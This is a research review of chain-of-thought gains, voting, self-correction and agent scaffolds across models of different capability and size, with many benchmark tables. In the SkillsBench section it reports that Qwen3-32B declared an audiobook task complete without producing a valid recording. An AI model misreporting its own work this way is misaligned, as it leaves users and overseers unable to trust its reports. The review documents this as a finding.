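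Because *w* varies so much, the choice of baseline also changes which of two models appears to gain more. Changing the baseline flipped the order for 20% of model pairs on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500 and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard, while changing the template flipped only 4 to 8%. Even among the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by at least 5 points under both baselines, 50 changed order.

The requested baseline also depends on how the request is worded. When the prompt didn't mention written working, nearly all GSM8K answers were long, and switching to the forced baseline reversed half of the pairs, so the two baselines agreed no more often than chance. Pushkin and colleagues used a similar prompt, the bare question, and so did Meincke and colleagues for one of their two baselines. When the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long. Accuracy under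 the forced baseline hardly changed across these wordings.

### Gains by capability

To test whether stronger models gain more, Ariel and colleagues fitted a line relating the models' gains to their baseline accuracy, the measure of capability. They took the accuracy and the gain from different templates so that random error could not create a correlation between them. The slopes below are in points of gain per point of baseline accuracy, with 95% intervals in brackets.

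| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.320 (−0.675 to 0.210) | 0.343 (−0.249 to 1.065) |
| MATH-500 | 0.033 (−0.295 to 0.642) | 1.066 (0.623 to 1.591) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.325 (0.196 to 0.444) | 0.823 (0.572 to 1.100) |

On MATH-500, a model that starts 10 points higher gains about 10.7 points more from written reasoning when the gain is measured against forced answers, but only about 0.3 points more when it is measured against requested answers. On GSM8K, the two slopes of gain against starting score have opposite signs. Neither slope is clearly different from zero, so the GSM8K results don't show whether stronger models gain more or less. However, the difference between the slopes is larger than chance would explain.

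Spontaneous reasoning flattens the requested slope because it raises a model's baseline, which makes the model look more capable, and lowers its gain. An outside measure of capability avoids the first problem. Ariel and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and found that gains rose with it under both baselines. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, the intervals for all four slopes lay above zero. Within this panel, stronger models therefore gained more in points on two of the three tests under either baseline. The requested baseline made this advantage look smaller, but when capability was measured by the index, the difference was clearly beyond chance only on BIG-Bench Hard.

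This may partly explain why the 2022 and 2025 results conflict. Wei and colleagues got direct answers by showing the model example problems followed only by their answers. In the panel of Ariel and colleagues, five such examples cut the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the direct answers in 2022 probably contained almost no reasoning. Meincke and colleagues asked for direct answers or gave the question with no instruction, and they used models with far more training in reasoning. Nobody has rerun their questions with forced answers, so it is unknown how much of their result this explains.

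### Gains by size

Gains follow a less consistent pattern with model size than with capability. Eight series in the panel contained models of the same family and generation in at least two sizes. The table shows how many of these series had gains that rose with the number of parameters.

| Test | Requested baseline | Forced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| MATH-500 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
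| BIG-Bench Hard | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

On MATH-500, the requested baseline makes larger models look better, the reverse of its effect on the slope with capability. One possible reason is that larger models in a series follow the request more often. On that test, *w* fell from 12.7% to 0.7% between the 9-billion and the 125-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3.5 family, and from 31% to 11% between the smallest and the largest model of Mistral 3. But on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 70B gave long answers more often than Llama 3.1 8B, 41% against 27%. The sample is also small, with only eight series, some of which have just two sizes, and coin tosses would give 4 of 8 on average.

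The earlier finding that chain-of-thought hurts small models mostly no longer holds. The smallest model lost accuracy with chain-of-thought in zero to three of the eight series, depending on the test and baseline.

Among the larger models, the three from Mistral 3 cover the widest range of sizes. The figures below use the forced baseline and count a correct answer even if the model wrote it in the wrong format.

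| Mistral 3 model and test | Forced answer | Chain-of-thought | Gain in points | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 billion, GSM8K | 24.3% | 94.4% | 70.1 | 93% |
| 13.9 billion, GSM8K | 29.4% | 95.1% | 65.7 | 93% |
| 675 billion, GSM8K | 56.2% | 96.8% | 40.6 | 93% |
| 8.9 billion, MATH-500 | 22.1% | 81.5% | 59.4 | 76% |
| 13.9 billion, MATH-500 | 26.7% | 83.8% | 57.1 | 78% |
| 675 billion, MATH-500 | 43.9% | 90.4% | 46.5 | 83% |

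Here the largest model gains the fewest points on both tests. The smallest already solves most of the problems with chain-of-thought, so extra size mainly improves the answers given without it. As a share of headroom, the gain is the same at every size on GSM8K and grows somewhat with size on MATH-500. Size and written reasoning are therefore substitutes when the gain is measured in points, but neutral or complementary when it is measured as a share of headroom. These results describe one model family and don't establish a general law, since the largest model activates only 41 billion of its parameters for each token and may differ from the other two in its training.

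Results from the six larger models and Qwen4-Max suggest that gains from written reasoning rise with capability, then shrink as models approach the top score on a test. On GSM8K, the four models with at least 70 billion parameters gained between 27.8 and 60.6 points over forced answers, compared with a panel median of 59.0. Qwen4-Max gained 6.1 points, but it had little room to improve because it got 90.2% of its GSM8K sample right with forced answers.

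### Where both baselines fall short

Neither baseline is very informative on HotpotQA, where chain-of-thought barely helps. The median gain was 0.7 points, and 21% of pairs changed order when the baseline changed, mostly because the gains were so close together. The formula with *w* also failed, because many correct answers are long names and an answer can run past 16 tokens without containing any reasoning.

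Forcing an answer also has side effects. One Qwen model with 35 billion parameters hardly ever reasoned in its requested answers on MATH-500, yet it scored 50.7% when Ariel and colleagues began its answer and 36.2% when they only asked for it. Beginning the answer evidently changed something other than the amount of reasoning. The slopes in the table above also depend on strict scoring, which rejects a right answer in the wrong format. Under looser scoring, the slope for requested answers was still flatter in every comparison, though chance could often explain the difference. All four tests are in English and have answers short enough to check automatically, and none involves the long, open-ended work for which people now use agents.

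### Which question each baseline answers

The requested baseline measures how much a user would gain by asking a model to reason instead of asking for a plain answer. A model that includes some working even when asked for a plain answer has less to gain, and that smaller gain is a real property of the model rather than a measurement error. Ariel and colleagues considered a hypothetical team that can use chain-of-thought with only a third of its models and makes plain requests to the rest. On MATH-500, choosing that third by gains over forced answers yielded 13.1 points less gain per chosen model than choosing by gains over requested answers.

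The forced baseline more closely measures how much a model's accuracy depends on written reasoning. It is also the better test of whether stronger models gain more from that reasoning, because it prevents the model from reasoning in writing in the control condition, which would hide part of the gain. It may soon be the only test available for the newest models. The current flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so researchers can get a direct answer only by asking for one or, where the developer allows it, by writing the start of the reply themselves.

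## Why should the gain depend on the model at all?

In the 2026 experiments with forced answers, gains from written reasoning rose with capability and then shrank as models neared the top score. Simple arithmetic about how mistakes add up can produce the same pattern.

### Errors compound over many steps

Suppose a problem takes *n* steps, a model gets each step right with probability *s*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the steps are independent of one another,

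P(success) = sⁿ.

The table applies this to a ten-step problem and three invented models. Direct accuracy is how often each model answers correctly without writing the steps, whether by recall, guessing or computation inside the network.

| Model | Step reliability | Success with ten written steps | Direct accuracy | Gain in points | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −4 | none |
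| Middle | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.25 | +35 | 46% |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +10 | 52% |

The weak model loses a little accuracy because it nearly always makes a mistake somewhere in ten steps. The strong model rarely makes one, but it could already answer most problems directly, so it gains fewer points than the middle model. The 2022 results look similar. PaLM 8B lost slightly on GSM8K, and PaLM 62B gained more than PaLM 540B on the easier MultiArith.

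The gain shrinks for the most capable models only because their direct accuracy catches up. Success with written steps rises faster as each step becomes more reliable. One more point of step reliability adds 1.4 points of success at 0.80 and 8.7 points at 0.98. On problems that no model can answer directly, the gain would equal sⁿ, the full success rate with written steps, and would keep growing with capability.

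As problems get longer, the largest gain shifts toward stronger models. Over 100 steps, the middle model succeeds 0.6% of the time and the strong one 37%. Among the same models, middling ones could therefore gain most in a study of short problems and strong ones in a study of long agent tasks, even before counting runs where a weak model fails to follow its scaffold.

### Long tasks by model size

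The formula also gives the number of steps *H* at which success falls to 50%:

H = ln(0.5) / ln(s).

If errors are independent, a model with a step reliability of 0.95 has about a 50% chance of completing 14 steps without a mistake. At 0.99 the same chance extends to about 69 steps, and at 0.999 to about 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues from this that tests made of short questions can understate progress, since raising step reliability by less than one percentage point can make the feasible task ten times longer.

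They then measured how long models of different sizes can keep doing a simple task correctly. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. In every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total, without written reasoning. The prompt supplied the plan and the facts, so a larger model could not do better by knowing more.

All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models above 4 billion parameters were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger ones kept the total right for many more turns. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Combining parallel outputs from a smaller model did not reproduce the benefit of a larger one. Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes per family, too few to fit a scaling law, but they saw no sign that the benefit of size was shrinking.

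In *Where Larger Models Excel*, Lin and Huang (2026) looked for the source of such advantages in the models' reasoning. They compared Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-120B with GPT-OSS-20B, on questions where the larger model's success rate over ten runs was at least 60 percentage points higher. Another language model described what the larger model had done better. In its descriptions, the larger model often used the problem's constraints to rule out options and check intermediate steps, while the smaller model relied on trial and error. In programming tasks, the larger model kept better track of changing variables. But Lin and Huang told the describing model which answer was right and asked it to explain the success, so its descriptions are only suggestive.

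### When steps are not independent

The formula has a constant step reliability, which doesn't fit Qwen3-32B's early failures. At a constant 99% per turn, the model's chance of having made no errors would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Its reliability must have dropped as runs went on, even in those still free of errors.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause by rewriting the record of earlier turns. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. This loss was smaller in larger models and nearly disappeared in those with more than 200 billion parameters. When they planted errors in the record, accuracy fell further, and larger models were no less vulnerable.

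The loss from long texts pushes success below sⁿ, especially for small models, which shifts gains further toward large ones. Sensitivity to earlier errors makes no difference if the first mistake is fatal, but it makes recovery less likely on tasks that allow it, and increasing model size does not help. Training in reasoning does seem to help. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Merely prompting a model to reason did not have this effect.

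Recovery itself pushes success above sⁿ. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), every model could recover from some of the errors that the researchers inserted into its reasoning, although all except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. If a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability *r* at each step, its chance of being right changes from step to step as

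Pₜ₊₁ = s × Pₜ + r × (1 − Pₜ).

With *r* at 0.2, the three invented models succeed 50%, 81% and 96% of the time after ten steps. The weak model gains 35 points instead of losing 4, and the middle one gains 56. If only the stronger models can recover, the weak model still loses 4 points, and the gap between it and the stronger models widens.

Problems also differ in difficulty, so using the average step reliability in the formula underestimates success. If reliability is 1.00 on half of a test's problems and 0.90 on the other half, the average is 0.95, which gives 60% success over ten steps. The actual average success is 67%, and the error grows with the number of steps.

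### Voting amplifies the most common answer

Voting among several answers, as in self-consistency, depends on the model in another way. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability *p*. The majority of 11 independent votes is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* votes out of 11. An accuracy of 0.6 becomes 0.75, and an accuracy of 0.4 becomes 0.25. The gain is about 22 points at an accuracy of 0.7 and only 10 points at 0.9, so it too peaks in the middle.

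When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any single wrong answer. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis et al., 2024) defines a question's difficulty as the probability of the most common wrong answer minus the probability of the right one. If the difference is negative, more votes push accuracy on that question toward 100%, and if it is positive, toward 0%. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still get the question right by voting if each wrong answer comes up less often than that, which is more likely on open questions than on multiple-choice ones.

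Most tests mix easy and hard questions. Suppose each question on a test has two options, and a model picks the right one 80% of the time on 60% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. It scores 64% with one attempt per question and 69% with a majority vote over 11 attempts, but with unlimited votes its score falls to 60%, because it then gets every hard question wrong. Chen and colleagues observed this kind of rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered high-school physics questions. A stronger model gains more from voting to the extent that its most common answer is right on more questions, until it has few mistakes left to correct.

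Voting can make small models' results worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models from two families on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Voting made results worse on 57% of the questions for one family and 66% for the other, and agreement among the votes did not indicate which answers were right.

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested voting among five chains of thought on two models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. They calculated what a perfect selector would achieve by voting only on the questions where it helps. In all 12 comparisons, the selector's accuracy was 9% to 74% higher than that of voting on every question, with less than a third of the computation. Real systems have no such selector, but the difference means that votes regularly overturned right answers.

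Independence is a strong assumption for votes too. Separate samples from one model come from the same weights, so across a whole test they tend to be right or wrong together. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the effective number of votes as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ),

where γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand votes are worth about ten independent ones. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% that independent signals would have achieved.

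### Self-correction can spoil right answers

A model can also review its own answer and revise it. Let *a* be its accuracy before the review, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *d* the share of right answers that it spoils. The review raises accuracy only if

(1 − a) × r > a × d.

A review raises the accuracy of a model that starts at 50% if *r* exceeds *d*, but for a model that starts at 90%, *r* must be more than nine times *d*, because the model has nine right answers to spoil for every wrong one to repair. A review that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones raises the first model's accuracy by 12.5 points and lowers the second's by 1.5. If a model revises only the answers it doubts, the gain depends as much on recognising errors as on fixing them, because *r* then counts only the wrong answers that the model both doubts and repairs, and *d*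 only the right answers that it both doubts and spoils.

Repeating the review doesn't remove this limit. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if *r* and *d* stay constant, accuracy converges to r / (r + d), whatever its starting value. The paper's formula closely matched the accuracy of eight models over five rounds of review.

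Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested the condition across model sizes and found a problem with earlier measurements. Models often state their first answer in a form that the grading software can't read. If the second attempt is readable, it counts as a repair even when the model hasn't changed its answer. The table shows the effect of review on four Qwen3.5 models, in percentage points, counting only changes between two readable answers. ARC is a set of school science questions.

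| Test | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| MMLU | −2.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| ARC | −4.7 | −5.3 | +0.3 | −0.8 |

The two smaller models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their answers, and their overall scores usually fell. The two larger ones changed at most 3.1%, and their scores barely moved. Under ordinary scoring, the 9-billion-parameter model appeared to gain 14.5 points from review on MMLU. The gain fell to 5.3 points when the software forced a readable answer out of the same reasoning before and after the review, so review may have helped somewhat more than the table suggests.

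The study had only one model at each size, so something other than size could explain the contrast. Chen and colleagues also tried two much larger models, one with 550 billion parameters. Review changed their accuracy by up to 27.5 points, but none of that came from replacing one readable answer with another. Those runs were small and contained many unreadable answers. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, review produced real gains of about 1 to 5 points for the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models.

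The results are weak partly because models often miss mistakes in their own output that they would catch in text from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured this blind spot at 64.5% on average, with no clear difference between large and small models. Words such as "But" or "However" in the output prompted more corrections, so the models could find some of these mistakes but did not start checking for them on their own. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models also make "deeper" errors that are harder to fix. If so, *r* could fall just as rising accuracy makes the condition harder to meet.

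Results for reasoning models are more favourable. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently with repeated correction, although later rounds added less. Some methods in that benchmark used web search, which can catch errors that a model would miss by itself.

### Written steps allow serial computation

A model may need to write down intermediate steps because the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Within a layer it can do many calculations side by side, but a calculation that needs the result of an earlier one usually has to happen in a later layer. Following five cups through a long series of swaps is hard for such a network, because the positions after each swap depend on all the swaps before it. If the model writes down the positions after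 each swap, it can read them back and work out the next swap with all its layers available.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much more a transformer can compute with a given number of written steps on an input of length *n*.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
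| About log *n* | Only problems in L, the class that needs memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Among others, everything a finite-state machine can recognise, such as the final order of the cups |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, the class that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The claim that these classes differ is partly a standard conjecture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a related result for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. Such a transformer can compute anything a circuit of *T* logic gates can if it writes *T* steps. In the proof, each written token is the output of one gate, and the next step looks up the outputs it needs. They also trained small transformers on the mathematical form of the cup problem, which is combining permutations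 of five objects. Models that wrote the steps could solve it well, while accuracy without written steps mostly stayed near the 20% expected from guessing.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealised form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to look up earlier tokens. Neither result requires a large model. A small one could in principle do any of this, but if it makes a mistake in one step out of twenty, it will still fail on long problems.

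He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured the gap between theory and trained models on a similar problem with 60 possible states. Small transformers trained without written steps could follow about 8 moves with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Extra layers can therefore partly replace written steps, but only up to a limit. With written steps, four-layer models made no errors at any length up to 128.

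The much larger Qwen3-32B, which had no special training on this problem, did far worse when it was given the problem in words. With its full chain-of-thought, it was right 62% of the time after four moves and 29% after eight. Without the chain, no Qwen3 model scored above 3%, and replacing it with filler text of the same length did not help.

Trained models can also fail at tasks that one pass could do in theory. Adding a list of numbers does not require serial computation. Yet Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) could not reliably add more than six dictionary values at once without written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100.

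On MATH-500, He and colleagues erased the chains of four reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer at once. Accuracy without the chain ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model. The chain added 52 to 60 percentage points, with no clear trend by size. The largest model therefore closed at least 78% of its headroom, while the model that started at 13% closed at most 69%. In the ten-step example's terms, the larger model had higher direct accuracy, which reduced its gain in points, and more reliable steps, which increased the gain by about as much.

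## Do agent scaffolds help strong models more than weak ones?

Several controlled studies from 2026 tested whether scaffolds help strong models most, as expected if errors compound over an agent's many steps. The results were mixed, with the weakest model gaining most in some studies, the strongest in others, and a model in between in the rest.

Few of these studies compare a scaffold with no scaffold, because a model needs some kind of loop to act. They usually measure how much a richer scaffold improves on a plain one.

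### Models in the middle gained most from improved scaffolds

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested different models as the agent while a second model kept revising the agent's scaffold. The agent started with a minimal scaffold and worked through tasks in batches. After each batch, the second model, the scaffold writer, read the record of the agent's attempts and edited the scaffold, mostly by adding skills. Each task was scored on an attempt the writer had not yet seen, so no task could benefit from its own record.

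Six models were each tested as the agent on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (500 real issues from Python projects), MCP-Atlas (500 requests that each take several tool calls) and SkillsBench, run without its ready-made skills. The table gives each model's starting score, its score with the best of three scaffold writers, and the gain in points.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
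|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% → 8.0% (+4.4) | 3.6% → 4.6% (+1.0) | 0.0% → 5.8% (+5.8) |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% → 40.0% (+19.3) | 25.0% → 29.3% (+4.3) | 4.7% → 5.8% (+1.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% → 42.0% (+15.8) | 28.0% → 35.0% (+7.0) | 0.0% → 7.0% (+7.0) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% → 68.4% (+2.4) | 42.4% → 46.0% (+3.6) | 5.8% → 20.9% (+15.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% → 76.0% (+2.8) | 54.0% → 57.2% (+3.2) | 24.4% → 27.9% (+3.5) |
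| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% → 76.8% (+2.6) | 61.0% → 64.6% (+3.6) | 25.6% → 31.4% (+5.8) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the gain peaks at Qwen3-235B, while the weaker Qwen3-32B and the three Claude models gain far less. On MCP-Atlas, the gain peaks at GPT-OSS-120B, but the peak is lower and flatter. SkillsBench shows no clear pattern. Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-235B started about one point apart on it, yet one gained 15.1 points and the other 1.1. SkillsBench has only 86 tasks, so each is worth 1.2 points.

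Taking the best of three writers slightly overstates the gains. Haiku 4.5 gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with one writer but scored lower with the other two. The average gain across the three writers still peaks at Qwen3-235B, with 4.3 points for Qwen3-32B, 17.9 for Qwen3-235B and 2.4 for Opus 4.6.

Lin and colleagues argue that gains were smaller on either side of the peak because strong models had little room left to improve and weak ones failed to use what the scaffold offered. The odds of success suggest a different explanation. Qwen3-32B's odds on SWE-bench Verified rose by a factor of 2.3, much like those of Qwen3-235B (2.6) and GPT-OSS-120B (2.0). Its gain in points seems small mainly because it started at 3.6%. The Claude models' odds, however, rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.2. Lack of room can't explain that, since a factor of 2.3 would have taken Opus 4.6 from 74.2%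 to about 87%. Perhaps these models already used most of the methods in the new skills.

### Some weak models left the help unused

To find out why weak models gained little, Lin and colleagues examined the SkillsBench runs. In SkillsBench, an agent has to load a skill with an explicit command before it can read the instructions, and then it has to follow them. Another language model, which did not see the agents' names, judged whether each agent had followed the skills it loaded.

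| Model | Runs that loaded a skill | Loaded runs that followed it | Runs that did both | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.1% | 14.2% | 3.6% | 5.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.6% | 44.2% | 19.7% | 7.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.4% | 60.0% | 47.6% | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.9% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.7% | 75.7% | 72.4% | 5.8 |

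One skill failed to load because of a formatting rule. Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the load command in the same message as its analysis and plan, and the software accepted only a command sent alone. A less strict scaffold would have accepted the message, so the failure came partly from a mismatch between model and scaffold.

Qwen3-32B failed to follow a skill's instructions in a task to turn an essay into an audiobook. The skill listed several text-to-speech methods to try in turn. The model's first attempt failed because a file was missing, and it never tried the other methods. By the tenth turn it had declared the task complete without a valid recording. Such lapses grew more common as runs went on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored Qwen3-32B's adherence at 0.52 just after it loaded the skill and 0.13 at the end, compared with 0.89 and 0.80 for Opus 4.6.

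Neither failure corresponded to smaller gains on the test where Lin and colleagues measured them. Qwen3-32B loaded and followed a skill in fewer than one run in 25 and Opus 4.6 in nearly three out of four, yet both gained 5.8 points. The same failures may have limited Qwen3-32B's gain on SWE-bench Verified, which was smaller than the middle models' gains, but Lin and colleagues did not measure the failures there.

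The choice of scaffold writer mattered much less than the choice of agent. Lin and colleagues tried seven writers with three agents, and the average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any test. The smallest writer, Qwen3.5-9B, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points against 2.3 for Opus 4.6. In one task, both wrote skills with the same five steps. For an agent already in use, the choice of writer could still determine whether adding a scaffold was worthwhile, since the average gain on MCP-Atlas was 3.6 points with Opus 4.6 as the writer and 0.6 with Qwen3-235B.

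### Open-ended tasks favoured the strongest models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, compared two finished programming scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product with many tools. They ran both with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on three tests, for a total of 60 configurations. All models ran with thinking mode off.

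On SWE-bench Pro, where the agent repairs reported issues in existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.00 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 for the strongest. The change is ten tasks out of 300, which could be chance. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped the mid-strength ones most. It hardly helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and added almost nothing for the strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without it. DeepSeek-R1 made only about 8 tool calls per task in OpenCode, half as many as in the simpler scaffold, so it too seems to have made little use of what OpenCode provides.

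Public results on the easier SWE-bench Verified also show a smaller scaffold advantage with a stronger model. Hu and colleagues found that the OpenHands scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.60 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.47 with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. The advantage also fell from 29% to 16% of the points mini-SWE-agent left to gain, so the smaller room for improvement explains only part of the decline.

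The order reversed on larger and less predictable jobs. In ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild an entire program from scratch, with a working copy to experiment on. In GitTaskBench, the tasks vary and require using existing code. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better with OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the benefit began at Qwen3.6-Max in one family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the other. These samples had only 70 and 54 tasks, respectively. Hu and colleagues later ran the two newest models on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, where OpenCode added 8.80 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

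DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.34 points on ProgramBench, from 45.14%, but only about 0.6 on SWE-bench Pro, where its lower starting score of 33.7% left more room to improve. Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on issue repair, a popular type of benchmark, which would leave less for a scaffold to improve.

Hu and colleagues also tested which parts of a scaffold helped by adding components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and running the two newest models on ProgramBench. Tools for reading and editing files added 4.57 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.54 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Helper agents designed for this kind of task added 5.91 and 4.46, but general-purpose helpers lowered both scores. Compressing the record of earlier work also lowered them, by 4.86 and 3.85 points, probably because it discarded details the agent needed later. All the components together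 added 7.37 and 6.21 points. How much a model gains from a richer scaffold therefore depends on which components it includes, since some help and others hurt. They did not repeat this analysis on weaker models, so it can't show which components those models would have been able to use.

The useful components seem to have worked by adjusting how much the agent explored. When rebuilding one program, Qwen3.7-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro could waste effort on small experiments or start writing code too soon. One run with mini-SWE-agent made 133 experiments on the working copy and passed 25% of the tests, while the full set of components cut the experiments to 43 and raised the pass rate to 68%. In another case, the components raised the number of experiments from 3 to 45, and the pass rate rose from 62% to 75%.

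### A test on GAIA with two flaws

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered a prediction before collecting data: the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models. GAIA is a set of questions that require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 questions at Level 1 and 86 harder ones at Level 2, three times each, in three scaffolds:

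- ReAct, a single loop that alternates between reasoning and acting;
- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which one model plays three roles and can revise its work;
- planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan and then carries it out.

Starace measured sensitivity as the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold, and rejected the prediction because Opus 4.7, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap at Level 2. That result depends on how one treats a software defect. Anthropic's servers sometimes answered a request for a web page with an error code that Anthropic's client software could not read. The next request included the faulty answer, so the server rejected it and the attempt ended. This happened in 314 attempts, all by Claude models in the two planning scaffolds.

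| Model | Level 2 gap, defective runs counted as failures | Level 2 gap, defective runs left out | Planner-Actor-Rater minus planner-then-executor (counted / left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | +20.2 / +26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | +2.3 / +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | +4.3 / +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 16.7 | −10.9 / −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | −4.3 / −4.3 |

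If the defective runs count as failures, Haiku has the largest gap and Opus the third largest. If those runs are excluded, Opus's gap is slightly larger than Haiku's. Counting them attributes Anthropic's error to the scaffold, but excluding them probably removes many of the harder runs, because the defect tended to occur after the software had dropped earlier web addresses from a long record.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser but no text editor, while the other two had web search and an editor. ReAct was the worst scaffold at Level 2 for every model except Haiku, so most of the gaps combine the effects of planning and tools. The last column of the table avoids this problem by comparing the two scaffolds with the same tools. Haiku, the weakest model, is by far the most sensitive to which of the two it uses. The other four models' scores differ by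 at most 11 points between the two scaffolds, with no clear relationship to model strength.

The comparison with equal tools therefore fits the prediction that Starace rejected, at least for the weakest model. But Haiku's gap comes largely from doing badly with planner-then-executor. At Level 1, it scored 45.9% with ReAct and 22.6% with planner-then-executor, a much larger drop than any other model's. So a weak model can be very sensitive to its scaffold because the wrong one hurts it so much, which is not the same as gaining from a scaffold.

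### More structure can do harm

A prompt alone can cause the damage. *It's Not the Capability* (Cho, 2026) tested six models on HEAT-24, a set of 24 small office and programming tasks, with three prompts of increasing length, for a total of 432 runs. The light prompt gave only a role and the task. The balanced prompt added a four-step procedure and a list of files the model could change. The strict prompt set out six stages with explicit criteria for success. None of the models worked in a loop with tools, so the study tests only instructions, which are one part of a scaffold.

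Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters solved none of the tasks with the light prompt, 58.3% with the balanced one and 4.2% with the strict one. Some structure helped it find the right file, but the strict prompt seems to have imposed more structure than it could handle. Gemma 4, also with about 2 billion parameters, scored 91.7% with all three prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 95.8% with the light prompt to 58.3% with the balanced one and 66.7% with the strict one. Qwen3.5-122B, running with extended thinking, did best with the strict prompt, at 91.7%.

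Cho suggests that strict instructions help reasoning models and hurt chat models, but drew this distinction after seeing the results, which came from only one model of each kind. Each model attempted each task only once per prompt, so the 95% interval around a score of 58.3% runs from about 37% to 78%. All 18 of Gemini's failures with the two longer prompts were formatting errors in which it wrapped the required data in explanatory prose. It still completed every file-editing task. Software that extracted the data from its replies might have prevented much of the drop in its score.

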